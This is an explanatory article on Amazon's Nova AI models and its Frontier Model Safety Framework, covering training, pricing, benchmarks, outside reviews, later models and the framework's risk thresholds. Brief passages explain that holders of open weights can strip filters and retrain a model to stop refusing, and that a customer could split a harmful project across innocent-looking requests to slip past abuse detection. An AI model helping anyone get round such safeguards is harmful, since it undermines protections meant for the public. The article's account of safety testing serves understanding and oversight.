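# Amazon Nova models (2024–2025) and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

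## The Nova models, how they were built and how customers use them

Amazon Nova is a family of AI models that Amazon introduced on 3 December 2024 at re:Invent, the annual conference of its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier write text, Canvas makes images and Reel makes short videos. Customers use the models mainly through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for calling AI models over the internet without receiving the models themselves. After the December launch, Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a policy on when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. It tested Premier, the most capable Nova model, against this policy and released it on 30 April 2025.

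Amazon already sold other developers' models through Bedrock, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, so it could offer customers models without building Nova. In the launch press release, Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head of artificial general intelligence, explained why it built Nova. He said Amazon had about 1,000 generative AI applications in progress internally, which gave it a close view of what developers still struggled with. He named speed, cost, customisation, drawing on a company's own documents, and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task of several steps using other software.

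Amazon's most concrete selling point for Nova was price. It said that Micro, Lite and Pro were at least 75 percent cheaper than the best-performing models in their respective classes on Bedrock. The figure depends on how Amazon assigns models to classes, and it does not cover Premier. Still, it shows that Amazon intended Nova to be a cheaper in-house option alongside other developers' models, which stayed on sale. The price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* includes models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral.

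### The line-up and the early promises

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Amazon charges by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once. Amazon says a window of 300,000 tokens holds about 30 minutes of video. One million tokens hold a document of more than 400 pages or a 90-minute video.

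The token prices below come from TokenCalc's *Amazon Nova Models*. LLMReference's *Amazon Nova Premier on AWS Bedrock* gives the same prices for Premier. AWS prices image and video generation separately.

| Model | Input | Output | Context window | Release | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Text | Text | 128,000 | 3 Dec 2024 | $0.035 / $0.14 |
| Lite | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 300,000 | 3 Dec 2024 | $0.06 / $0.24 |
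| Pro | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 300,000 | 3 Dec 2024 | $0.80 / $3.20 |
| Premier | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 1,000,000 | 30 Apr 2025 | $2.50 / $12.50 |
| Canvas | Text, images | Images, up to 4.2 million pixels | n/a | 3 Dec 2024 | Priced separately |
| Reel | Text, one reference image | Six-second video at launch | n/a | 3 Dec 2024 | Priced separately |

AWS gives conflicting release dates for Premier. The model card in *Nova Premier* lists the launch as 31 October 2025, but the general availability announcement, *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025), is dated 30 April.

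Amazon missed several of the targets it had announced for Nova. In its December press release, it promised Premier for the first quarter of 2025, but it released the model 30 days after the quarter ended. A private beta of four to five weeks preceded the launch, so some customers probably had access around the end of March. Amazon had also said it would support more than two million input tokens in early 2025, but Premier launched with one million, and Pro and Lite stayed at 300,000. Nova Sonic, a speech model promised for the first quarter, was delayed until April.

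### How Amazon trained the models

The technical report *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes Micro, Lite and Pro as Transformers, the standard design for language models. A Transformer is a neural network that predicts each new token by weighing all the earlier tokens in its window. Amazon trained the models on a mix of licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data in more than 200 languages, with emphasis on 15 of them.

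For Premier there is a fuller account in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, a questionnaire of 100 items that Amazon answered for Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Amazon told the centre that it gathers data by licensing, by crawling the web, by generating synthetic text and by paying people to write or label examples. It named one licensor, the New York Times. It divided Premier's training into four stages:

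1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token across the large mixed dataset. Most of its knowledge of language and facts comes from this stage.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Amazon trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it learns to carry out a request instead of merely continuing the text.
3. **Reward modelling.** People compare responses, and Amazon trains a second model to predict which one they prefer.
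4. **Preference training.** Amazon adjusts the main model towards the responses that people prefer, for quality and for what the company calls responsibility.

The third stage minimises what Amazon calls a pairwise cross-entropy loss. In its usual form, a reward model gives each response a score, and the loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the response people preferred, r₂ is the score of the one they rejected, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as r₁ rises relative to r₂. The fourth stage used two methods. In Proximal Policy Optimization, the main model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the main model towards high-scoring responses in small steps. Direct Preference Optimization adjusts the model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without scoring them. Amazon also used a separate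 reward model for its responsible-AI rules, so Premier's training, and not only the filters around it, makes it less likely to produce harmful text.

Canvas and Reel, by contrast, are latent diffusion models. One network compresses images or video frames into a compact numerical form called a latent, and a second learns to remove noise from latents, guided by the user's text prompt. To generate an image or video, the system starts with random noise, removes the noise over many steps, and decodes the result into pixels.

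Amazon trained the Nova family on AWS, using its own Trainium1 chips and Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors. It has not disclosed which of these chips it used for Premier, or how many.

### What Amazon withholds

Amazon has not disclosed Premier's number of parameters (the model's learned values, or weights), the size of its training dataset, or the computing power, time, energy and money used to build it. It also has not named its web crawler or reported how much the training data overlapped with the tests it later used to advertise the model. This overlap affects how much a benchmark score is worth, though Amazon is not the only developer that leaves it out.

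*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) puts these gaps in context. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the index yearly, and the December 2025 edition covered 13 companies. Two researchers independently scored each company on 100 items, each worth one point or none, and the companies then had a chance to respond. The team scored Amazon on Premier.

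Amazon's item scores add up to 39, against an average of 40.69 for all 13 companies. It earned 6 of 34 points for the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 15 of 30 for the model and its release, and 18 of 36 for use after release. The averages were 9.2, 13.8 and 17.8, so Amazon was below average only in the first group. Its total was two points lower than in 2024, but that change means little because the team replaced 55 of the 100 items in between.

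Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon zero on basic model properties, although Amazon had disclosed some of them. The item covers the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture, and gives no partial credit. Amazon gave the inputs and outputs but left out the size and wrote that the architecture was "not fully disclosed". It also failed the three related items, on the detailed architecture, whether Premier derives from another model, and the computing power that a response takes. For the last item, Amazon gave speeds (0.9 seconds to the first token, then 63 tokens per second) but no computing figure. Five other companies, including Google and OpenAI, also scored zero on all four items.

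The index measures how open a company is about its practices, not whether those practices are good. Amazon earned a point for stating that it does not coordinate evaluations of the model with any government body or AI safety institute, and it would have earned the same point for describing such coordination in detail.

### Access through Bedrock and elsewhere

To use Premier on Bedrock, a developer opens an AWS account, obtains a key, and sends a request with the model's identifier and a prompt. Amazon's servers run the model and send back the text, and the weights never leave those servers. With an open-weights release such as Meta's Llama, by contrast, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

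The difference matters a good deal for safety because someone who holds the weights can remove any filter and retrain the model to stop refusing, whereas a Bedrock customer has to go through Amazon's checks. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that one system blocks or alters malicious prompts, another screens the model's output, and Bedrock also runs automated abuse detection. Businesses can add their own filters with a Bedrock tool called Guardrails.

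How well these protections work is hard to judge, because Amazon has published no comparison of Premier's behaviour with and without them, and no count of the customers it has warned or cut off. Amazon's privacy terms also limit what it can learn. Bedrock does not store prompts or responses, no human reviews them, and the Nova team receives no usage data from the service. These terms appeal to customers such as banks and hospitals, but they also mean that Amazon depends heavily on automatic systems to spot a customer who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

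Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it offered Premier through two channels, Bedrock and the website nova.amazon.com, which was open to adults in the United States. Neowin's *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model* was therefore not quite right about Premier when it described the Nova series on launch day as exclusive to Bedrock customers. The website's data terms are nearly the reverse of Bedrock's, since Amazon keeps the conversations there and may use them to improve its services, including its AI models. LLMReference also lists Premier at OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models, at the same price as on Bedrock. Because Amazon never released the weights, OpenRouter presumably passed requests on to Amazon's servers. What matters for safety is that Amazon kept the weights and could filter what went in and out, although a reseller does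 add some distance between Amazon and the person typing the prompt.

Because Amazon keeps the weights, it can also withdraw a model, and it has done so. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Premier entered "Legacy" status on 13 March 2026, which closed it to new customers, with an end-of-life date of 14 September. Canvas and Reel were due to follow on 30 September, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* confirms that requests to them now fail. The same schedule doesn't list Premier as either awaiting retirement or already retired, and it sets no retirement date for Micro, Lite or Pro. The withdrawals were part of a change of plan. In July 2026 The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported that Amazon was moving its people and computing power to a single new frontier model, while keeping a few products such as the next-generation Nova 2 Lite.

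### Distillation and what it saves

Amazon presented Premier as a model for hard tasks and also as a teacher. Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, so that the student comes close to the teacher on a particular kind of work at a fraction of the running cost. Amazon (2025), in the technical report *Amazon Nova Premier*, names Pro, Lite and Micro as the possible students. On Bedrock the process runs as follows:

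1. The customer chooses a teacher and a student and supplies prompts typical of the job, for example several thousand questions from its help desk.
2. Bedrock sends the prompts to Premier and collects the responses.
3. Bedrock fine-tunes the student on the resulting pairs. This is the same kind of training as the supervised stage above, with Premier's responses in place of human-written ones.
4. Bedrock hosts the finished model privately, and the customer calls it like any other. The customer can pay by the token or, for steady heavy use, reserve capacity.

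The student model learns to imitate Premier only on the kinds of prompts in its training data. For example, a Lite model distilled on insurance claims does not get better at writing software. The student also learns Premier's mistakes unless the customer checks the responses before training on them.

Amazon published a gain for only one task, making API calls, which means turning a request into the correct command for another program. It reported that a distilled Pro was 20% more accurate at this than ordinary Pro and consistently matched Premier. The task was a favorable choice, and it is unclear whether the 20% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Stanford CRFM did not credit the figure as evidence of benefit because it did not measure results in real use.

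The cost savings from distillation are easier to check. A company that sends one million requests, each with 1,000 input tokens (roughly 750 English words) and 200 output tokens, would pay $5,000 on Premier, $2,500 for input and $2,500 for output. The same requests would cost $1,440 on Pro, $108 on Lite and $63 on Micro. AWS charges the same on-demand token price for a customised Nova model as for the ordinary version, so a distilled Pro would cost $3,560 less than Premier per million requests, and a distilled Lite $4,892 less.

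A company has to weigh these savings against the cost of making the student model. Generating Premier's responses to 10,000 training prompts of the same length would cost only $50 at the list price, but the training run and any reserved capacity are extra. The staff time for assembling prompts and testing the result may well cost more than both. A company making one million requests a month could recover all this quickly, but one making 10,000 would save about $36 a month by switching from Premier to a distilled Pro.

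## What the benchmarks and outside reviews show

At launch, Amazon said Nova offered "frontier intelligence" and "industry-leading price performance". The price-performance claim is well supported for Micro, Lite and Pro. The intelligence claim is weaker, because Pro came close to the leading general-purpose models of late 2024 but rarely beat them, and Premier trailed its rivals on most of the tests Amazon chose.

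### Pro, Lite and Micro in December 2024

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. In its December 2024 technical report, Amazon tested its own models and compared them with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It used the highest scores those developers had published. Where it found none, it ran the tests itself and marked the results with a dagger (†). The report's speed figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models.

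| Model | MMLU | GPQA | MATH | IFEval | HumanEval | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nova Pro** | 85.9 | 46.9 | 76.6 | 92.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 89.3 | 58.0† | 78.3 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 48.4† | 76.6 | 89.8† | 90.2 | 163 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9 | 55.1† | 86.5 | 91.7† | 87.8† | 58 |
| **Nova Lite** | 80.5 | 42.0 | 73.3 | 89.7 | 85.4 | 157 |
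| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.3 | 37.5† | 69.4 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0 | 41.7† | 70.2 | 87.4† | 87.2 | 113 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.9 | 45.1† | 77.9 | 91.6† | 81.1† | 190 |
| **Nova Micro** | 77.6 | 40.0 | 69.3 | 87.2 | 81.1 | 210 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 68.1 | 33.5† | 58.7 | 86.1† | 81.1† | 283 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 | 30.4 | 51.9 | 85.0† | 72.6 | 157 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains competition math problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and HumanEval contains 164 short programming problems.

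On the eight core text tests in the report, Pro beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on IFEval, and it trailed by 11 points on GPQA. It was about level with GPT-4o, with four wins, one tie and three losses. Micro did better for its class, beating Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B on all eight. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further and credited Micro with a clean sweep of 12 tests, HumanEval included. Amazon's own figures show a tie on HumanEval. (The review discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board.)

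These comparisons didn't always give the models the same number of worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, a reading test, Amazon gave Nova six examples, while the rivals' scores are based on three. On ARC-C, a school science test, Nova had none and most rivals had 25, so the differences don't all favour Amazon.

Amazon's strongest results were in agentic work. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of API calls, Pro scored 68.4, compared with 68.9 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Amazon's own run of GroundUI-1K, where a model has to find a button or field in a screenshot, Pro scored 81.4 and the best rival scored 59.9.

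The comparison also left out OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which were already on sale. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The "frontier intelligence" claim therefore covered only models that answer directly, and even among those, Pro was more often a close second or third than first.

### Canvas and Reel

Amazon reported two automatic scores for Canvas, both higher than those of five rival models, and a blind comparison on about 1,000 prompts. On image quality, an outside vendor's raters preferred Canvas in 54.5% of cases and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 39.1%. They preferred Canvas to Google's Imagen 3 by 48.2% to 46.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with that number of prompts.

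Reel's best result was for consistency, or how well people and backgrounds keep their shape from frame to frame. On about 700 prompts, raters preferred it to Runway's Gen-3 Alpha by 67.0% to 23.9% and to Luma 1.6 by 74.7% to 20.2%. On overall video quality, its lead over Luma was only 51.1% to 45.5%. Amazon chose the prompts and the competing models, but the raters did not know which model had made which video.

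### Simon Willison's first-day review

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped create the web framework Django, published *First impressions of the new Amazon Nova LLMs* on 4 December 2024, the day after the launch. It was one of the earliest outside reviews. He wrote a plugin to call the models from his own computer, then compared prices and tried a handful of tasks.

His price comparison supports Amazon's claim. The table gives the rivals' prices from his review, in dollars per million tokens, and Nova's discount, calculated from its price list.

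| Nova model | Rival | Rival's price, input / output | Nova cheaper by, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.0375 / $0.15 | 7% / 7% |
| Lite | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.075 / $0.30 | 20% / 20% |
| Lite | GPT-4o mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | 60% / 60% |
| Lite | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 / $1.25 | 76% / 81% |
| Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $1.25 / $5 | 36% / 36% |
| Pro | GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | 68% / 68% |
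| Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 / $15 | 73% / 79% |

Nova Pro cost about as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The discount was large relative to OpenAI and Anthropic but modest relative to Google. Amazon's 75 percent figure left out Google's models because Bedrock customers could not use them at the time. Willison also warned that token prices alone do not show which model costs less to use, because each developer's software splits the same text or image into a different number of tokens.

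He tested Lite and Pro on a low-resolution photograph of pelicans crowded onto rocks and called their image handling solid. Lite's description cost 0.0136 cents, while Pro's was twice as long and cost 0.231 cents. He estimated that describing all 67,771 pictures in his photo library at Lite's rate would cost $9.21. DeepLearning.AI's review later reported incorrectly that he had done so.

In a much harder test, Willison asked Pro to convert a long budget request from DARPA, the US military's research agency, into formatted text. Pro stopped around page 9 and missed some tables. The attempt cost 15.5 cents. Willison called the document absurdly challenging and did not fault the model for the result.

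To test coding, he asked Pro for a Python function that downloads a spreadsheet file and loads it into a database. He called the answer "spot on" and thought he might have to retire the question as too easy. He put the cost at 0.0087 cents, which matches Micro's price, but at Pro's price it would be about 0.2 cents. The models did badly when he asked them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code.

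Willison also found that the models did not process the sound in videos and that their context windows were well short of Gemini's one to two million tokens. His sharpest complaint was about getting credentials for Bedrock, which he called "horrifyingly difficult". He followed another developer's guide, which ran to 17 steps. AWS has since simplified the process, and customers can generate a single key in the Bedrock console, according to its model card for Premier.

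Willison concluded that Amazon "may have earned a spot among the top tier of model providers", but described his trials as an initial vibe check and not particularly comprehensive. A one-day trial like his can show that a model works, what it costs, how hard it is to access and where it fails badly. But he ran only a few prompts, once each, and didn't give the same prompts to rival models, so his results can't rank Pro against GPT-4o. His verdict also relied heavily on price, where his evidence was strongest.

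### Premier against its rivals in April 2025

Amazon intended Premier to compete with the leading models. It published the results below, which compare Premier with Pro, two Claude models and GPT-4.5. The dagger again marks rival models' scores that Amazon measured itself.

| Test | Premier | Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.4 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 90.1† | 91.3† |
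| GPQA Diamond (science) | 57.1 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 16.0 | 5.3 | 4.7† | 18.0† | 30.0† |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 82.0 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 88.0† |
| BigCodeBench Hard (coding) | 28.1 | 22.3 | 30.4 | 32.8 | 33.1† |
| MBXP (coding, five languages) | 78.4 | 65.9 | 80.0† | 79.6† | 83.3† |
| IFEval (instructions) | 91.5 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 93.3† |
| MMMU (reasoning about images) | 68.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 74.4 |
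| OCRBench-v2 (documents) | 56.9 | 53.7 | 46.2† | 47.9† | 53.4† |
| CharXiv (describing charts) | 84.6 | 70.5 | 84.3 | 88.7† | 90.0 |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 48.8 | 40.6 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| EgoSchema (long video) | 73.8 | 72.1 | – | – | 68.8† |
| TallyQA (counting objects) | 61.5 | 54.0 | 40.4† | 53.2† | 52.3† |
| SimpleQA (facts, with web search) | 86.3 | 84.6 | 87.4† | 91.1† | 89.1† |
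| Berkeley Function Calling | 63.7 | 60.8 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 70.3 |
| ScreenSpot Web Text (finding text on screen) | 91.7 | 88.3 | – | 90.0† | 14.0† |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon (finding icons) | 84.0 | 76.7 | – | 85.4† | 23.5† |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.4 | – | 49.0 | 62.3 | 38.0 |

Premier leads outright in four of the 18 rows: OCRBench-v2, EgoSchema, TallyQA and ScreenSpot Web Text. Amazon measured every rival score itself in eight rows, including these four. Premier leads outright in none of the other ten, where at least one rival's score came from elsewhere. This doesn't show that Amazon tilted the tests. Documents, video and web pages were among its stated priorities for Premier, and it published its prompts so that others could repeat the work.

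Constellation Research's *AWS rolls out Nova Premier on Amazon Bedrock* likewise described Premier as better than Pro and behind the other three in most categories, but perhaps good enough for many uses at the price. Neowin was blunter and used the word "underwhelming" in its headline.

Amazon also compared Premier only with models that answer directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an extended thinking mode, which Amazon did not use, and GPT-4.5 has none. Yet in Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025), the highest-scoring models were all reasoning models, led by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high. Artificial Analysis placed Amazon among the companies that had joined the big American laboratories "near the frontier", which is a fair description but a weaker one than Amazon's own.

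### How much of a gap is chance

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so a model's score would shift a little with a different set. Amazon estimated the size of this shift with a standard formula for a 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Nova Premier scored 57.1% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For Premier, this is 1.96 × √(0.571 × 0.429 / 198) ≈ 0.069, or ±6.9 points.

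The margin of error for the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Premier and Pro, with margins of 6.9 and 7.0, it is 9.8 points, so Premier's 7.1-point lead could be due to chance. For Premier and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is 9.5 points, so the 10.9-point gap is probably not due to chance. This method is somewhat conservative because it treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions.

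By the same calculation, three of Premier's four leads over its nearest rival could be due to chance (5.0 points on EgoSchema, 8.3 on TallyQA and 1.7 on ScreenSpot Web Text). Amazon gave no margin of error for the fourth, on OCRBench-v2. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the formula gives Premier a margin of error of ±4.3 points. Premier's lead over GPT-4.5 there could also be due to chance, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 19.9-point lead over Premier is too large for that.

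The formula accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. It doesn't account for differences in prompts or in scaffolds, which are the programs that give a model its tools and run it step by step. Amazon used an internal scaffold for Premier on SWE-bench. The formula also leaves out any overlap between the questions and the training data, which Amazon has not disclosed. These effects can be larger than the margin. Premier's score on OCRBench-v2 rose from 56.9 to 61.2 when Amazon tested it again for a later report, probably because the test set-up had changed.

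### Speed, cost and independent scores

AWS called Premier the fastest and most cost-effective proprietary model "in its intelligence tier" on Bedrock. The speed claim holds among the models Amazon compared. Artificial Analysis measured 63 tokens per second for Premier, against 54 for GPT-4.5, 45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The cost-effectiveness claim is weaker. Premier's price was only a sixth lower than the one Willison had listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored higher on both GPQA and SWE-bench. Premier was also much worse value than Pro.

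Most independent quality scores date from well after Premier's launch in April 2025, so they are better evidence of how it aged than of where it stood at launch. *Amazon Steps Forward*, another DeepLearning.AI review, reported December 2025 results on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. Premier scored 32, while the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 73. Artificial Analysis then replaced three of the tests with harder ones, which lowered every model's score. Premier scored 19 on the new version, according to *Amazon Nova 2* in the model directory labindex, which lists Pro at 13 and Micro at 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led that version with 51.

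### Nova 2

Amazon announced the second generation on 2 December 2025. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) introduced Nova 2 Lite as a finished product and Nova 2 Pro as a preview. Both can reason before answering, and developers can set the level of reasoning to low, medium or high. In the Nova 2 technical report, Amazon compared both models with Premier and current rivals.

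| Test | Premier | Nova 2 Lite | Nova 2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.9 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.3 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 (command-line tasks) | 11.3 | 32.5 | 41.3 | 51.0 | 53.8† | 56.3† |
| τ²-bench Telecom (customer service) | 38.3 | 76.0 | 92.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 87.1 |

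Seven months after Premier's release, Amazon released Nova 2 Lite, a cheaper model that beat Premier on all of these tests. Amazon described it as seven times cheaper. By list price, it is about eight times cheaper for input and five times cheaper for output, though a reasoning model also produces more output for the same question. Premier still scored higher on a few visual tasks, including OCRBench-v2.

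Amazon wrote that Nova 2 Pro matched or exceeded the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "across broad benchmarks". *Amazon Steps Forward* counted the results and found Nova 2 Pro level or ahead on 10 of 16 tests against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 of 16 against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 8 of 18 against GPT-5.1. Nova 2 Pro scored 62 on an independent index with medium reasoning, roughly double Nova Premier's score but 11 points below Gemini 3 Pro Preview's. It was good at customer-service tasks but clearly behind in software engineering.

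Image generation also improved. Raters preferred images from Nova 2 Omni, which handles text, images, sound and video, to those from Canvas in 85.8% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Omni lost to OpenAI's GPT Image-1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

### Ergo and what remains on sale

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released its newest model, Ergo, which is not part of the Nova line. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) described it as the first open-weights model on Bedrock that Amazon had built from scratch. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time, which keeps running costs down. On AWS it costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and it generates more than 400 tokens per second. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026)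 noted that customers can download the weights from Hugging Face, whereas Amazon never released Nova's weights.

In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with open and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the strongest open rival in the table below. The last two rows are Amazon's own tests, which it built from work in its businesses and kept out of Ergo's training data.

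| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9† | 75.2† | 71.3† | 71.2† |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3† | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3† | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3† |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7† | 70.2† | 61.2† | 67.9† |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
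| AI SWE (Amazon's test) | 65.4 | 58.6† | 78.7† | 85.3† | 80.8† |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's test) | 20.5 | 13.1† | 72.6† | 60.1† | 44.9† |

Ergo beat every open rival on all three of Amazon's private tests. On the nine public tests, it came first among open models only once, and Kimi led the other eight. No model can have seen the answers to the private tests in training, but outsiders cannot check those tests. The AutomationBench-AA scores come from an independent leaderboard, where Ergo is within a few points of the best closed models. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported a weaker independent result from the Agent Arena Index, where Ergo ranked first among American open models by four points, fourth among all open models and 32nd overall.

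Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive in charge of its AI models, said Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close. His description is accurate for ordinary coding and office automation, but on long projects and scientific work, Ergo's scores are less than half of GPT-6 Astra's and less than a third of Claude Fable 5.2's.

In early November 2026, AWS's *Models at a glance* still listed the first Nova text models (Micro, Lite and Pro) and Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock. It did not list Nova 2 Pro or Premier, the flagship of the first generation. AWS marks Pro and Lite as active. Artificial Analysis labels Lite deprecated in *Nova Lite API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, meaning that it tests the model less often and recommends Nova 2 Lite instead. According to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), Nova 2 Omni has no retirement date,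 though employees described it as on basic maintenance.

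## How Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework works

Amazon's framework goes back to the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for evaluating and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Four more joined later. Amazon endorsed these commitments and published its Frontier Model Safety Framework around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave feedback during its development. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

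Amazon's central promise is not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds certain risk thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place. The promise covers only models that Amazon develops, so it doesn't apply to Claude or Llama on Bedrock. It also covers only severe risks to public safety. Amazon handles bias, privacy and similar problems under separate policies.

### The three thresholds

Amazon calls its limits Critical Capability Thresholds. Each one describes an ability that bars a model from public release until adequate safeguards are in place. A model crosses a threshold if it can do any of the following:

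- Give expert-level, interactive instruction that provides "material uplift" and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- Provide material uplift that would enable a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover new, high-value software flaws and to automate the development and exploitation of them.
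- Take over entirely from human researchers and automate every stage of work, from research to deployment, on frontier models that pose severe risk, for example because they speed up work on CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, beyond what public research and existing tools such as internet search already allow. Researchers can measure it with a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not. If 2 in 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a search engine and 6 in 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is four percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. Amazon doesn't specify how much uplift counts as "material", whether it would measure uplift as a difference or a ratio, or what success rate counts as "reliably".

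Testers cannot have volunteers build and release a weapon, so they have to use stand-ins such as written attack plans or harmless laboratory procedures. Amazon promises evaluations that correlate with the thresholds as closely as possible, but its staff still have to judge how far a good result on a stand-in would carry over to a real attack.

The baseline for measuring uplift can also change over time. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, but leaves open whether other companies' AI models count as tools. If they do, a Nova model could become much more useful for weapons work and still show little uplift, because rival models had improved too.

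Amazon joins the two parts of its cyber threshold with "and", so a model that was very good at finding new flaws but required the attacker to exploit them by hand would arguably stay below the threshold.

A model could automate much of AI research without reaching Amazon's threshold for that area. Suppose a model did 90% of the work on a new frontier model almost instantly, while people did the other 10% at their usual pace. Research could then run up to ten times as fast, but the model would not have replaced human researchers. The real speed-up would probably be smaller, since experiments also need computing time. Amazon set no lower level at which a large speed-up would require extra precautions. It has a single level in each area, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each have two for biological weapons and Microsoft has four.

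### From testing to release

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Amazon carries out a maximal capability evaluation, a test of the outer limit of what the model can do. It uses automated benchmarks, uplift studies and red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. Testing takes place during training and before deployment, and again before any major update to a released model.
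2. If the model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
3. Amazon adds safeguards. Safety measures stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and security measures stop outsiders from stealing the weights or tampering with the protections. Senior leadership reviews and approves the plan.
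4. Amazon carries out a safeguards evaluation, which tests whether these protections are adequate. If malicious users could still reliably draw out the ability, Amazon has to add more protections before it deploys the model.
5. Senior leadership reviews the results and makes a go/no-go decision.
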